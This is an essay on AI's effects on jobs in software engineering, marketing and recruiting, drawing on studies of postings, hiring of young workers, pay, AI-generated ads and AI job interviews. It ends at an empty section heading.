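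Software development job postings on Indeed have risen since Anthropic launched Claude Code in late February 2025, and Indeed Hiring Lab considers the timing too striking to ignore. On an index where February 2020 equals 100, postings must have stood at about 63 at the launch. FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2025), a series in the Federal Reserve's online database, shows them at 67 in early December 2025, and they reached 72.5 by the following June. More than half of the rise therefore came after early December. Postings rose faster as coding agents improved, which is the opposite of what one would expect if agents were mainly replacing engineers. Lower interest rates may also have contributed.

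Senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026. Jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37 percent, and some jobs belong to both groups. Companies were not looking only for senior people, but the increase looks more like demand for experienced people who can work with AI than a recovery for the whole profession.

Some of the AI jobs may involve building AI rather than using it to write ordinary software. Crane and Soto estimated in early 2026 that AI developers and start-ups employed less than 2 percent of US coders, too few to have much effect on total employment. But these employers could account for a larger share of a small increase in job advertisements.

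By November 2026, the recovery had stalled at technology companies. Across more than 9,000 such companies worldwide, open engineering jobs grew 29 percent in 2024 and 15 percent in 2025 but only 2.5 percent in the latest year, and there were fewer of them than in March (Rachitsky, 2026, *State of the tech job market*). Weakness in the wider American job market does not explain this, since employers across the country had more vacancies in October than at any time in over two years (Indianapolis Business Journal, 2026, *Job openings reach 7.7M, most in 2-plus years*).

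Actual hiring, however, has fallen every year since its peak in 2022, according to Rachitsky's figures. American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, less than half the 239,000 they hired at the peak. Because openings have risen while hires have fallen, he concludes that good engineers have become harder to find. Employers may also be taking longer to choose, or leaving advertisements up with little intention of hiring.

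The number of engineers can grow even when hiring falls this much. A company with 100 engineers that loses 20 in a year and hires 25 grows by five. If a few years later only five leave and it hires ten, it still grows by five, though its hiring has fallen by 60 percent. American workers in general have been changing jobs less, so the halving of engineering hires is compatible with the record headcount that Bessen reports. The fall in hiring is much harder on people without a job than on those who already have one.

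Rachitsky also found that openings had grown 56 percent for product managers and 43 percent for engineers since the start of 2023, while openings for designers were at a record low. The faster growth for product managers fits Ng's view that deciding what to build becomes the bottleneck once code is easy to produce. The low for designers could mean that product managers and engineers are taking over design work. But hiring of product managers has been flat or falling too, so these openings only weakly support the idea that broader jobs create more work.

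### Employment at 22 to 25

Young workers have done much worse than the totals suggest. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the best-known study of the subject, was updated by its three Stanford economists in August 2026. They used ADP payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, and followed employment in each group by age.

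In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three groups, employment at the same age grew by about 10 percent. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in 2022, there were 89 in 2026. There would have been 110 if their employment had grown as fast as in the other groups. 89 is 19 percent less than 110, which is the gap Brynjolfsson and colleagues report. Slightly less than half of that gap comes from growth in jobs such as cleaning and construction, so it does not mean that 19 percent of jobs were lost.

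Older workers showed no such gap. In the most exposed occupations, employment of people aged 35 to 49 rose by about 10 percent. The gap among young workers opened because employers hired fewer of them, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Companies did not dismiss young staff at a higher rate, and departures fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in others.

The losses also depended on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude to classify occupations by type of use. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it for help. This supports the optimists' idea that AI complements workers, though many beginners in software do the kind of work that people mostly have AI do.

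Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Of the several reasons they give for caution, education is probably the most important, because exposed occupations employ many more graduates. When they compared occupations with similar proportions of graduates, the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample it shrank from 19 to 6 and was no longer statistically significant. The lower figures would be closer to the truth if something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, had made young graduates less attractive to employers. But if AI mainly replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, adjusting for education hides part of its effect.

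The gap was also moving before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic and then lost ground. Of the relative fall of about 30 points since mid-2020, 13 points reversed that early gain. The other 17 points took young workers in exposed jobs below their 2018 and 2019 position, almost entirely after November 2022. A return to normal doesn't explain this further fall.

ADP's clients may not be typical, since they include few very small firms. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed jobs fell behind those in the least exposed by 13 points in the ADP data but by only about 2 points in a large government survey. The two sources differ mostly in education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where many software engineers work, the gaps are similar, at 23 and 21 points. This makes the ADP results more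 credible for software than for the economy as a whole.

The gap remains even without technology companies and computer occupations. That counts against the theory that it is only an after-effect of the technology hiring boom, but it also means that the 19 percent figure does not measure software jobs. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a 20 percent fall in employment among young developers.

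### A higher bar for beginners

Job advertisements show how employers changed their requirements for new developers. In *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, a paper for the labour economics institute IZA, Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) compared American software postings in the year before ChatGPT's release with those in the year after. They counted jobs requiring three years of experience or less as junior and those requiring four or more as senior.

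Junior and senior postings were both falling, but junior postings fell by 14 to 15 percent relative to senior ones. This relative drop was larger than in other computing occupations. Mechanical engineering, which is also technical but involves more work that AI cannot do, showed no similar drop.

Employers also asked for more experience. The average requirement rose from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 a year later. Nearly all the increase came from higher requirements for the same job titles, such as "software engineer". The change in the mix of titles advertised would have raised the average by only about 0.01 years on its own.

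The demand for more experience is what one would expect if employers were giving engineers broader jobs. Someone who decides how a program should work and checks what an AI agent has written will usually need more experience than someone who only writes routine code. In Gans's model, junior roles disappear for a similar reason. But employers also ask for more experience when many people are looking for work, because they can get it. Westby and colleagues cite earlier research that found this pattern in weak job markets, and many technology companies were cutting staff in 2023.

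The changes in required skills are also suggestive, but less reliable. Junior jobs made up a larger share of the postings that asked for problem solving, attention to detail and interpersonal communication than earlier trends predicted. The difference for communication was by far the largest, at 21 percentage points, but it compares the actual share with a prediction of zero, which the researchers reached by extending a downward trend. The difference for problem solving was under 4 points.

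Junior vacancies fell sharply even when they asked for skills in AI or machine learning. Between October 2022 and October 2024, these vacancies fell from 1,915 to 1,029, while senior ones asking for the same skills fell from 4,338 to 3,934. Westby and colleagues report declines of 86 and 10 percent because they divide by the later number. Dividing by the earlier number, as is usual, gives 46 and 9 percent, which is still a large difference.

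The speed of the change is a reason to doubt that AI caused all of it. Westby and colleagues found that the gap opened almost as soon as ChatGPT appeared, when it could write short pieces of code but could not do a junior engineer's job. *What is really happening to jobs?*, an evidence review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), makes the same point about young workers in general. It cites a later analysis by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, with more controls, in which the decline became notable only in 2024. Plausibly, other forces started the fall in junior hiring and AI has since helped to prolong it.

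More people have also been training as developers. According to the Associated Press' *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026), about 7.1 percent of recent computer science and computer engineering graduates are unemployed, partly because many students enrolled during the boom. A larger supply of graduates can raise unemployment even if companies hire as many as before. But it would not alone reduce the number of young people in work, so the fall in their employment in the payroll data suggests that demand has weakened too.

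Some graduates are finding broader jobs at smaller companies. The Associated Press describes one who sent out hundreds of applications without success before a civil engineering firm hired him to help it work out how to use AI. A year later he moved to an AI start-up. Colleges report that more of their graduates are going to small businesses. If many of these businesses are hiring their first technical employee, some of the work lost at large companies is reappearing at firms that are often not included in ADP's records.

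### Pay for those who are hired

Ng predicts that engineers with broader skills will earn more. The most favourable evidence is a September 2026 report from Indeed. According to the summary in *AI Is Hollowing Out Software Jobs* (Duprey, 2026), advertised pay has risen by about 46 percent since the start of 2021 in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 25 percent in the least exposed. Software is one of the exposed occupations, but the figures are not for software alone.

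The mix of job postings also shifted toward senior roles. In the most exposed occupations, entry-level jobs fell from 29 to 10 percent of postings, while senior jobs rose from 22 to 47 percent. The table shows how this shift changes average pay if pay at each level stays the same. The salaries are invented, but the entry-level and senior shares are from Indeed, and the middle level makes up the remainder.

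| Level | Advertised pay | Share of postings in 2021 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | $80,000 | 29% | 10% |
| Middle | $120,000 | 49% | 43% |
| Senior | $160,000 | 22% | 47% |
| Average of all postings | | $117,200 | $134,800 |

A shift toward senior jobs can raise average pay by 15 percent even if nobody gets a raise. Consistent with this, Indeed found that pay in jobs exposed to AI had risen about 5.7 percent relative to other jobs since ChatGPT's release, but only about 2.4 percent after adjusting for seniority. The figures show only that employers are advertising more senior jobs, which have always paid more. They don't establish Duprey's interpretation that employers are paying for experience in directing AI systems.

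The figures for senior jobs alone support Ng better. Advertised pay for these jobs rose 45 percent in exposed occupations and 28 percent in less exposed ones, which a shift from junior to senior postings cannot explain. But the senior jobs may have become more demanding. If employers now ask for eight years of experience instead of six, advertised pay will rise even if an engineer with eight years earns no more than before.

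Advertised pay for software jobs rose 2.1 percent in the year to December 2025, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Labor Market Trends* (2025) reports a 2.4 percent rise for all American jobs in the year to October. Advertised pay for developers therefore grew no faster than advertised pay overall in a year when developer postings were recovering and coding agents were spreading quickly.

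Crane and Soto found a similar pattern in pay records, with no visible change in the trend of coders' average wages in 2022. The smaller share of beginners should have raised the average, so an unchanged trend could mean that pay grew more slowly for engineers with a given amount of experience.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this by following people who stayed with the same employer, which removes most of the problem of a changing workforce. After inflation, these workers' base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed occupations than in others. Starting pay for older hires rose a little faster in exposed occupations, while starting pay for young hires showed no clear relationship with exposure. Companies seem to be offering somewhat more to attract experienced people from outside without giving existing staff the same increase.

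Developers aged 22 to 25 are a small exception. Their pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' pay for a time after ChatGPT's release, though the difference later shrank. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that companies may have stopped hiring lower-paid beginners, which would have raised the average pay of the young developers who remained. Another possible explanation is that fewer young people were available for these jobs, but high unemployment among computing graduates makes that less likely.

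Base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a senior engineer's income at a technology company, so base pay figures could miss any reward for broader work. Employers are also reluctant to cut wages, so weaker demand may reduce hiring long before it reduces pay. For now, there is some evidence for Ng's prediction among senior engineers who change jobs, but very little for the rest of the profession.

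### Several causes in the same months

Companies had many reasons to hire fewer engineers in 2022. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March, eight months before ChatGPT's release, which made it more expensive to finance projects that would take years to pay off. SIEPR cites two papers that found hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall after the first rate increase and before ChatGPT was released. A tax change that took effect the same year also made developers more expensive to employ, because American companies had to deduct the cost of developing software over several years instead of immediately. Studies disagree about how much the tax change mattered.

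Companies had also hired far more people than usual during the pandemic. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025), software is the only field where vacancies more than doubled in 2022, and it later had one of the steepest falls. After a boom like that, a company can go several years without hiring junior engineers because it still employs the ones it hired during the boom.

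The studies deal with some of these problems. Crane and Soto control for downturns that affect everyone in an industry equally, but not for those that affect coders in particular, as the tax change may have. They note that coders also fell behind outside the technology industries, where the tax change should have mattered less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got almost the same result when they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Their measure is based on years before 2020 and mostly reflects industries such as construction, so it may miss the effect on technology companies. A stronger argument is that the gap kept widening after rates started to fall.

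Even a perfect adjustment for all this would isolate only the overall effect of AI, and job broadening is just one part of that effect. Suppose three companies each stop hiring junior engineers. The first gives its senior engineers a coding agent and leaves everyone's role unchanged. The second merges its front-end and back-end jobs, so it needs fewer people for each feature. The third changes nothing else, but expects AI to improve and does not want to train people it might not need. Only the second has broadened its jobs, but all three would look the same in payroll records and job postings.

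The data do not record which tasks an engineer does. The closest evidence is Westby and colleagues' lists of required skills, but a company might ask for better communication because it merged two jobs or because it wants clearer emails. Occupational counts don't reliably show broadening either, because broadening can itself move someone from one category to another.

In a review of the evidence on layoffs, SIEPR reports that human resources executives see AI's influence more in merged roles and decisions not to hire than in dismissals. That fits the fall in junior hiring well, but it rests only on what executives say, and they do not estimate how many beginners they would have hired if the roles had stayed separate.

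## Marketing: one person for a whole campaign

Marketing jobs are harder to track than software jobs because official statistics split the work across more occupations. But researchers can test marketers' output more easily than engineers', since an online ad starts getting clicks as soon as it runs. The evidence therefore includes good experiments on individual steps of a campaign but much weaker data on marketing jobs.

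### From the brief to the results

If a bookshop wants more weekend customers, someone has to find out who might come, choose an idea, and write a brief, which tells writers, designers and media buyers what the campaign should achieve. AI already does much of this writing. Bradley (2026), in *Agencies find AI overuse is leading to brief bloat*, cites a survey by Basis Technologies in which 56.4 percent of marketers and agencies used AI for strategy, media or creative briefs. Nadja Bellan-White, who runs the agency M&C Saatchi in North America, estimated that clients used AI to write 85 percent of the briefs they sent it. She complained of documents hundreds of pages long with plenty of jargon and little vision. AI can evidently write a brief, but a person still has to decide what the bookshop should promise. An overlong brief also shifts work from the client to the agency staff who have to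 read it.

AI is most dependable at writing the copy. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), people who saw ads side by side chose the AI-written ones 51.14 percent of the time, or about half. On Facebook, the bookshop could type one line of text and have Meta's tool suggest variations to accept, edit or ignore. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers one of two AI models in early 2024. Advertisers given the model that Meta had trained on past click rates got 6.7 percent more clicks per view than those given a model that imitated selected examples. Both groups had AI, so the experiment measures the value of a better model, not the effect of replacing a copywriter.

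Results for images vary more. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) studied ads that ran on the Taboola platform in the summer of 2023. People clicked on 0.76 percent of the ads with AI images and 0.65 percent of the others. But that gap disappeared when the researchers compared ads the same advertiser had created on the same day for the same campaign. AI images did better only when they did not look AI-generated.

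Later results are more favourable to AI. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) describes an experiment by Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura with an outdoor-activities company on Instagram. Marketers generated background images with AI, checked them against the brand's standards and used test results to choose the best. These images had a click rate of 0.98 percent, compared with 0.65 percent for a professional designer's. Eighteen months later, the rates were 3.38 percent for the AI images and 3.24 percent for the company's newest human-designed campaign, so the AI images' advantage shrank from about 50 percent to 4 percent. The first comparison used one designer's work at one company, which is a small sample.

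NYU Stern reports that ads made entirely by AI got up to 19 percent more clicks than ads by human experts, while using AI to modify human-made ads brought no significant improvement. If that holds generally, companies gain little by passing drafts between a designer and an AI tool, and a marketer with good visual judgment could often manage without the designer. However, ads got 31.5 percent fewer clicks when people were told that AI had made them, so designers would keep more of their value wherever advertisers had to disclose this.

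Software also does much of the placement. An advertiser can give Facebook up to five versions of a text, and Meta's system favours the ones that perform best. A person still sets the budget and is responsible for how the company spends it.

The last step is analysis, where AI is less reliable. Clicks are easy to count, but the bookshop wants sales and needs to know how many customers would have come anyway. Jiang and colleagues measured clicks because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal. AI therefore helps Andrew Ng's full-stack marketer most in the middle of a campaign, while the beginning and end require the most judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about engineers.

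### One person with an AI agent and two people without one

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, tested several of these steps together. They recruited 2,234 Americans, without selecting for marketing experience, and gave them 40 minutes to make as many ads as they could for a think tank's annual report. Each person worked with either another person or an AI agent built on GPT-4o. The agent could chat, write, edit, and choose or generate images, but could not submit an ad. The human pairs could also generate images with AI.

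The numbers of ads in the table are worked out from the paper's totals.

| | Two people | One person with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ads per worker | About 3.8 | About 5.8 |
| Ads per team | About 7.7 | About 5.8 |
| Text quality, on a 7-point scale | | 0.32 higher |
| Image quality, on a 7-point scale | | 0.14 lower |
| Click rate on X | | No significant difference |

The human pairs made more ads in total, but people with an AI agent made 50 percent more per worker. At these rates, a company that wanted a fixed number of ads would need a third fewer people. Some of the gain may come from avoiding coordination, because both members of a pair had to approve each ad. Nobody worked alone without the agent, so Ju and Aral can't separate the help AI gave from the time the pairs lost by working together.

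They then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they got 4.9 million views and 7,546 clicks. The two kinds of team had similar click rates, and the estimates suggest that any real difference was smaller than about 6 percent. Each extra point of text quality brought only about 3.5 percent more clicks, so the AI teams' advantage of a third of a point added about 1 percent.

AI therefore increased the number of ads without making them noticeably more effective. The AI teams' ads were also more alike, so the extra ones give a company fewer chances of finding a good idea than more varied ads would. Professional copywriters might have gained less from the agent than these recruits did. But the agent dates from 2024, and newer ones are probably less weak with images.

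### Broader marketers, or marketing by other people

OpenAI's data on ChatGPT messages showed marketers doing work from other occupations and people in other occupations doing marketing work, but the data don't show who ends up with the job.

Some agencies say they want people with a broader range of skills. Digiday's *‘There’s no room for purists’* quotes an executive whose agency is moving away from "one dimensional" hiring. But PMG, another agency in the article, focused its hiring on software development, engineering and AI automation. An agency can broaden what it does by hiring engineers without broadening its copywriters' jobs.

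Job advertisements are also ambiguous. American marketing listings fell 8.2 percent in 2025 while the number of employers advertising rose more than 5 percent, according to Allwork.Space's *Marketing Teams Got Smaller In 2025 Even As Hiring Expanded* (2026). Listings per employer therefore fell by about 13 percent. Companies may have been replacing three specialists with one generalist, or many small businesses may have been hiring their first marketer. Listings for growth marketing, which often combines advertising, data analysis and product work, rose 33 percent, according to BriefGlance's *The Great Marketing Reset* (2026).

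Mentions of AI are easier to count, but they don't measure how broad a job is. Indeed Hiring Lab found that the share of marketing postings mentioning AI rose from 8.4 to 14.9 percent during 2025. Axios' *The labor market's surprising bright spot* (2026) reports that, across all occupations, about a quarter of postings that mention AI do so only for show. Even an employer that does want a copywriter to use ChatGPT may still want that person only to write copy.

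No one seems to regularly measure how many tasks in-house marketing jobs combine, or how much marketing work people in other occupations do, though these data would settle the question. As with web developers, the official categories can hide broader jobs, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts marketing specialists and market research analysts in one occupation. Graphic designers have their own category, so if marketers took over design, the only sign in the data might be a fall in the number of designers, which could have other causes.

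### More marketers and fewer vacancies

Marketing employment was still growing in the latest detailed figures. Kaplan Collection Agency's *Are Marketing Jobs Growing Faster Than the Rest of the U.S. Labor Market?*, a debt collector's summary of official data, puts employment in core marketing occupations at 1.67 million in May 2025, up 5.7 percent from two years earlier. Employment in all occupations grew about 2.4 percent over the same period. But the official survey pools three years of responses, so its figures would barely reflect a change that began in 2025.

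Marketing managers had a median salary of $166,790, and there were 395,240 of them, according to Wagedex's *Advertising and Promotions Managers vs Marketing Managers*. The government expects about 2,910 more of these jobs a year until 2035, or growth of about 0.7 percent a year (Wagedex, 2026). Median pay for marketing specialists and market research analysts rose 5.5 percent in two years, from $74,680 to $78,760 in 2025, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*. That roughly matched inflation, so any premium specialists earn for broader work is too small or too rare to show in the median.

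Official statistics count copywriters together with other writers and authors, so they don't show how many copywriters have lost work or what the rest earn. The closest evidence is the steep fall in freelance content writing on Upwork, but that is weak evidence of what has happened to copywriters on a payroll.

Marketing vacancies look weaker than marketing employment. In June 2026, American marketing postings were roughly 30 percent or more below their February 2020 level, while postings for all jobs were 1 percent above it, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. As in software, the two trends can coexist if few people leave their jobs. Across the American economy, the share of workers quitting each month had been at or below 2 percent for almost a year.

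Some changes in demand for marketers in 2026 clearly had causes other than AI. Georgia CEO's *U.S. Marketing Jobs Rebound in Q1 2026 as Hiring Picks Up* (2026) reports that listings for in-house marketers rose 10.7 percent in the first quarter, after a weak end to 2025. War then broke out in the Middle East, and demand for marketers fell in almost every country that the consultancy Trust Insights (2026) tracks. These markets rarely move together, and AI is unlikely to have changed marketing in all of them within the same 60 days. In Switzerland, vacancies in a group of occupations that includes marketing specialists and financial analysts fell 10 percent in 2025. kmu.admin.ch's *Artificial intelligence begins to weigh on the labor market* attributes falls like this partly to AI and partly to a subdued economy.

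Agencies have lost jobs, but mergers make the cause hard to identify. EMARKETER's *Ad industry jobs fall by 6,900* (2026) reports that American employment in advertising, public relations and related services fell 1.4 percent in the year to August 2026, from 482,900 to 476,000. Omnicom and IPG, two of the largest agency groups, cut more than 8,000 jobs before they merged, and the combined company planned 15,000 more cuts worldwide. A merged company needs only one finance department, with or without AI. If slightly under half of the 15,000 cuts were in the United States during that year, they would account for the whole decline.

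Other agencies were short of work. S4 Capital shrank from about 7,000 employees to 6,200 in a year as clients spent less, according to AdNews' *S4 Capital cuts 11% of workforce* (2026). Many of its technology clients were spending on AI capacity instead of marketing. In a sense, AI led to those job losses, but by reducing clients' marketing budgets rather than by broadening roles. Brinsa (2026), in *Fact Brief*, adds that the five big agency groups use AI in the same parts of their business but have had diverging results this year, so AI is unlikely to be the main reason some are doing worse than others.

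Beginners may be losing opportunities in marketing too. MediaPost's *How Cutting Entry-Level Agency Jobs Impacts The Entire Industry* (2026) describes an industry report suggesting that agencies have ended the apprenticeship model that trained their future leaders. But at the agency PMG, 80 of the 190 roles filled in 2025 were for people early in their careers, and it planned a similar number for 2026.

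### More campaigns for the same customers

If AI makes campaigns cheaper, companies will probably run more of them. Whether that keeps marketers employed depends on the price elasticity of demand for campaigns, for which there seems to be no published estimate. The extra campaigns may also not be worth much, because people have limited attention and many campaigns just take customers from a rival.

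A simple model shows how this affects jobs. Suppose two companies compete for a fixed group of customers worth $480,000 in profit, and each company's share of the customers equals its share of all the campaigns. If each company chooses the most profitable number of campaigns given what the other is doing, then:

campaigns per company = value of the customers ÷ (4 × cost of a campaign)

In the middle column of the table, marketers' pay is the whole cost of a campaign, and AI halves it. In the last column, $6,000 of the original $10,000 pays for advertising space, and AI halves only the other $4,000.

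| | Before AI | AI halves the whole cost | AI halves only the marketers' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a campaign | $10,000 | $5,000 | $8,000 |
| Campaigns per company | 12 | 24 | 15 |
| Each company's share of customers | Half | Half | Half |
| Marketers' work (before AI = 100) | 100 | 100 | 62.5 |

In the middle column, the number of campaigns doubles and no company gains a customer, but the amount of work for marketers stays the same. Competition between companies can therefore keep marketers employed even when the extra campaigns add no value. The last column is more realistic for most advertising, and it shows the work falling by more than a third. The work would fall further if the extra campaigns pushed up the price of advertising space. The model leaves out campaigns that tell people about something they would not otherwise have bought, which would add both value and work.

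In the Facebook experiment, advertisers with the better model created 18.5 percent more variations of their text but did not create more ads. This is only weak evidence that demand is inelastic, because both groups already had an AI writing tool and the price of an ad had not changed.

Extra ads are valuable if a company can find the good ones among them. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026), the best AI-refined ad had a 45.1 percent higher open rate than the best human one, and AI had refined all of the top six. But testing also uses up people's attention. At the 0.14 percent click rate in Ju and Aral's field test, a company would need to show each of two ads about 300,000 times to reliably detect that one had a click rate a fifth higher. At the average of $7.53 they paid per click, that would cost roughly $3,000 per ad, or about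 $60,000 for 20 ads, even if AI wrote them for free. Methods that drop weak ads early cost less, but they still require showing the ads to people.

Demand for marketing is probably most elastic among small businesses that could never afford a campaign before. The bookshop's first campaign would add to the total amount of marketing. But its owner is also the most likely to make the campaign with AI alone, and then it would not add to the demand for marketers.

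## Recruiting: one person for a whole hire

Companies may run more marketing campaigns if each one costs less, but few would hire a second accountant just because accountants had become cheaper to find. Demand for recruiters therefore depends mostly on how many people companies want to hire. AI can still change how many recruiters each hire requires, and enough people work on each hire to make merging their roles attractive.

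### From the posting to the signed offer

Suppose a hospital needs a payroll manager. A recruiter agrees on the requirements with the finance director and writes the posting. A sourcer finds candidates, the recruiter screens them, and a coordinator books the interviews. The recruiter and the finance director then interview the candidates and choose one. The recruiter persuades that person to accept, and the coordinator prepares the contract.

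| Hand-off | What the next person has to find out |
|---|---|
| Recruiter to sourcer, after writing the posting | Which requirements the director would drop for a good candidate |
| Sourcer to recruiter, before screening | Why the candidate replied, and what the sourcer told them |
| Recruiter to coordinator, before scheduling | Who should meet the candidate, and how soon |
| Coordinator to recruiter, before interviewing | What the candidate asked while arranging a time |
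| Recruiter to coordinator, after the candidate accepts | The agreed salary, start date and any exceptions |

A full-cycle recruiter avoids all five hand-offs. The finance director still has to explain the job and give an opinion on the candidates, and merging the recruiting roles does not shorten those conversations.

AI makes it easier for one person to cover the other steps. StaffingHub, a trade publication, describes recruiters directing an AI sourcing tool, judging the candidates it finds and correcting its mistakes. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, says AI can also draft messages to candidates and summarise interviews. It warns that a fluent AI conversation can still include irrelevant questions or reward a way of speaking unrelated to the job.

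Persuasion may be harder to automate. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* describes a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, in which participation was about a quarter lower when the researchers disclosed that AI did the matching. If candidates react the same way to AI-written messages, a recruiter who saves time on each message will have to send more of them.

Merging roles also removes jobs in which recruiters learn the work. Coordinating can lead to recruiting, as at GitLab, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Human Resources Specialists* mentions work as a human resources assistant as one way into the occupation. A coordinator sees why candidates withdraw and which managers take too long to decide. If software books the interviews, beginners need another way to learn this, much as they do in software engineering now that junior hiring has fallen. The company also loses a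 specialist's speed. A recruiter who also interviews and negotiates would probably have to let AI write most of the messages to match the weekly target of GitLab's sourcers.

### AI interviews for call-centre jobs

The best evidence on any one step of hiring is about interviewing. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested what happens when AI conducts job interviews but people still decide whom to hire. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, which paid about $280 to $435 a month.

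The researchers randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applications to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Full interviews lasted 10 to 20 minutes, and human and AI interviewers followed the same guide. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results and decided whether to offer a job.

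The table leaves out the applicants who could choose. The timings cover only people who applied remotely and went on to start work.

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Share that led to an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Median days from application to first interview call | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Median days from that call to the offer decision | 2.6 | 6.7 |
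| Median days from application to first day at work | 19 | 22 |

Applicants in the AI group were 12 percent more likely to get an offer, 18 percent more likely to start work and 17 percent more likely to stay at least a month. Extra offers account for most of the difference in starts and retention. Among people who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were 6 percent more likely to start and 6 percent more likely to stay at least a month. In the latest version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less productive.

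The AI interviews covered more topics on average and drew out more information relevant to hiring. Recruiters knew which interviews AI had conducted, so they may also have been more lenient towards people they had not spoken to. But leniency alone would probably have produced worse hires, and there is no sign of that. When AI conducted the interview, recruiters relied less on it and more on the language test.

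When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78 percent chose AI, perhaps because it could interview them immediately. Those who chose AI had slightly lower test scores. Five percent of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to AI, and the agent had technical trouble in 7 percent of cases.

The timings matter most for job broadening. AI reached applicants sooner, but recruiters then took about four days longer to decide. A recruiter who receives a recording has to learn what they would already know about the applicant from conducting the interview. Automating the interview therefore created a new hand-off and narrowed the recruiter's job. The delay may be mostly waiting rather than extra work, and the difference in total time was only marginally significant.

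The higher offer rate also depended on PSG's clients needing a steady supply of staff. Recruiters could make an offer to anyone who met the standard, but a hospital with one vacancy hires only one payroll manager. To make 100 offers, PSG would need about 1,150 applications with human interviewers and about 1,030 with AI. If the number of offers were fixed, AI would automate part of the recruiting work, and its better interviews would also reduce the total amount.

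Jabarian and Henkel estimate that an AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03. A human interview costs about $2.48 at Philippine wages and $6.37 in a high-wage country. With the cheapest AI and a $10,000 set-up fee, a company would break even after 8,475 interviews in the Philippines or 1,972 in the high-wage country. These estimates leave out any extra time recruiters spend reviewing AI interviews.

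After the study, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to PSG, which had supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. He cautions in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that voice AI is probably best suited to high-volume, structured roles. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about hiring for call centres, but much weaker evidence about roles where an employer interviews five people and has to persuade one of them to leave a good job.

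### More postings and applications, but no more hires

AI can also create recruiting work by making it easier to advertise jobs and apply for them. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) reports an experiment on an online marketplace for remote work. In mid-2023, the marketplace offered a random selection of new employers a first draft of their job posting, written by GPT-3.5 from a sentence or two of instructions. These employers were 19 percent more likely to post a job and spent 44 percent less time writing it.

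But AI-written postings were 15 percent less likely to lead to a hire, according to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*. The two effects almost cancel out (1.19 × 0.85 = 1.01), and the researchers found no increase in hires. Some of the additional employers only wanted to see who would apply. The AI drafts were also vaguer about the skills required, which made good matches harder to find.

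An earlier version of the paper, *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024), reports that employers with access to AI received 106,565 more applications. Reading them at one minute each would take almost 1,800 hours. This extra recruiting work adds to demand for recruiters only if companies pay people to do it. The new employers in this experiment did their own hiring and put less effort into searching. Applicants bore most of the cost, and Wiles and Horton estimate their losses at six times the value of the time employers saved.

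Jobseekers use AI to write too. On one freelance marketplace, Cui, Dias and Ye found that applicants wrote 17 percent of cover letters with the site's AI tool after it launched. A careful letter used to suggest that an applicant was able and interested, but it is weaker evidence when AI can write one in seconds. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) simulates a market in which written applications convey nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hire the ablest fifth of workers 19 percent less often than before and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. This is an extreme case, since real applications still contain some information.

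Jobseekers can get help with writing without misleading employers. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* reports an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers, some of whom got help from software that did not use generative AI. Those who got help had résumés with fewer errors that were easier to read. Employers hired them 8 percent more often and were no less satisfied with them. Correcting someone's own account of their experience probably preserves more information than having AI write a letter for them.

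If applications become less informative, employers have to learn more from tests and interviews, which could mean more work for recruiters. Companies are receiving more applications, according to Hospitality Net's *AI hiring is here. It's making companies — and job seekers — miserable*. But in a survey it cites, more than half of organisations already used AI to recruit in 2025. When an AI interview costs a few dollars, a company with a thousand extra applicants may buy more interviews instead of hiring another recruiter.

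### How a hiring slump can look like automation

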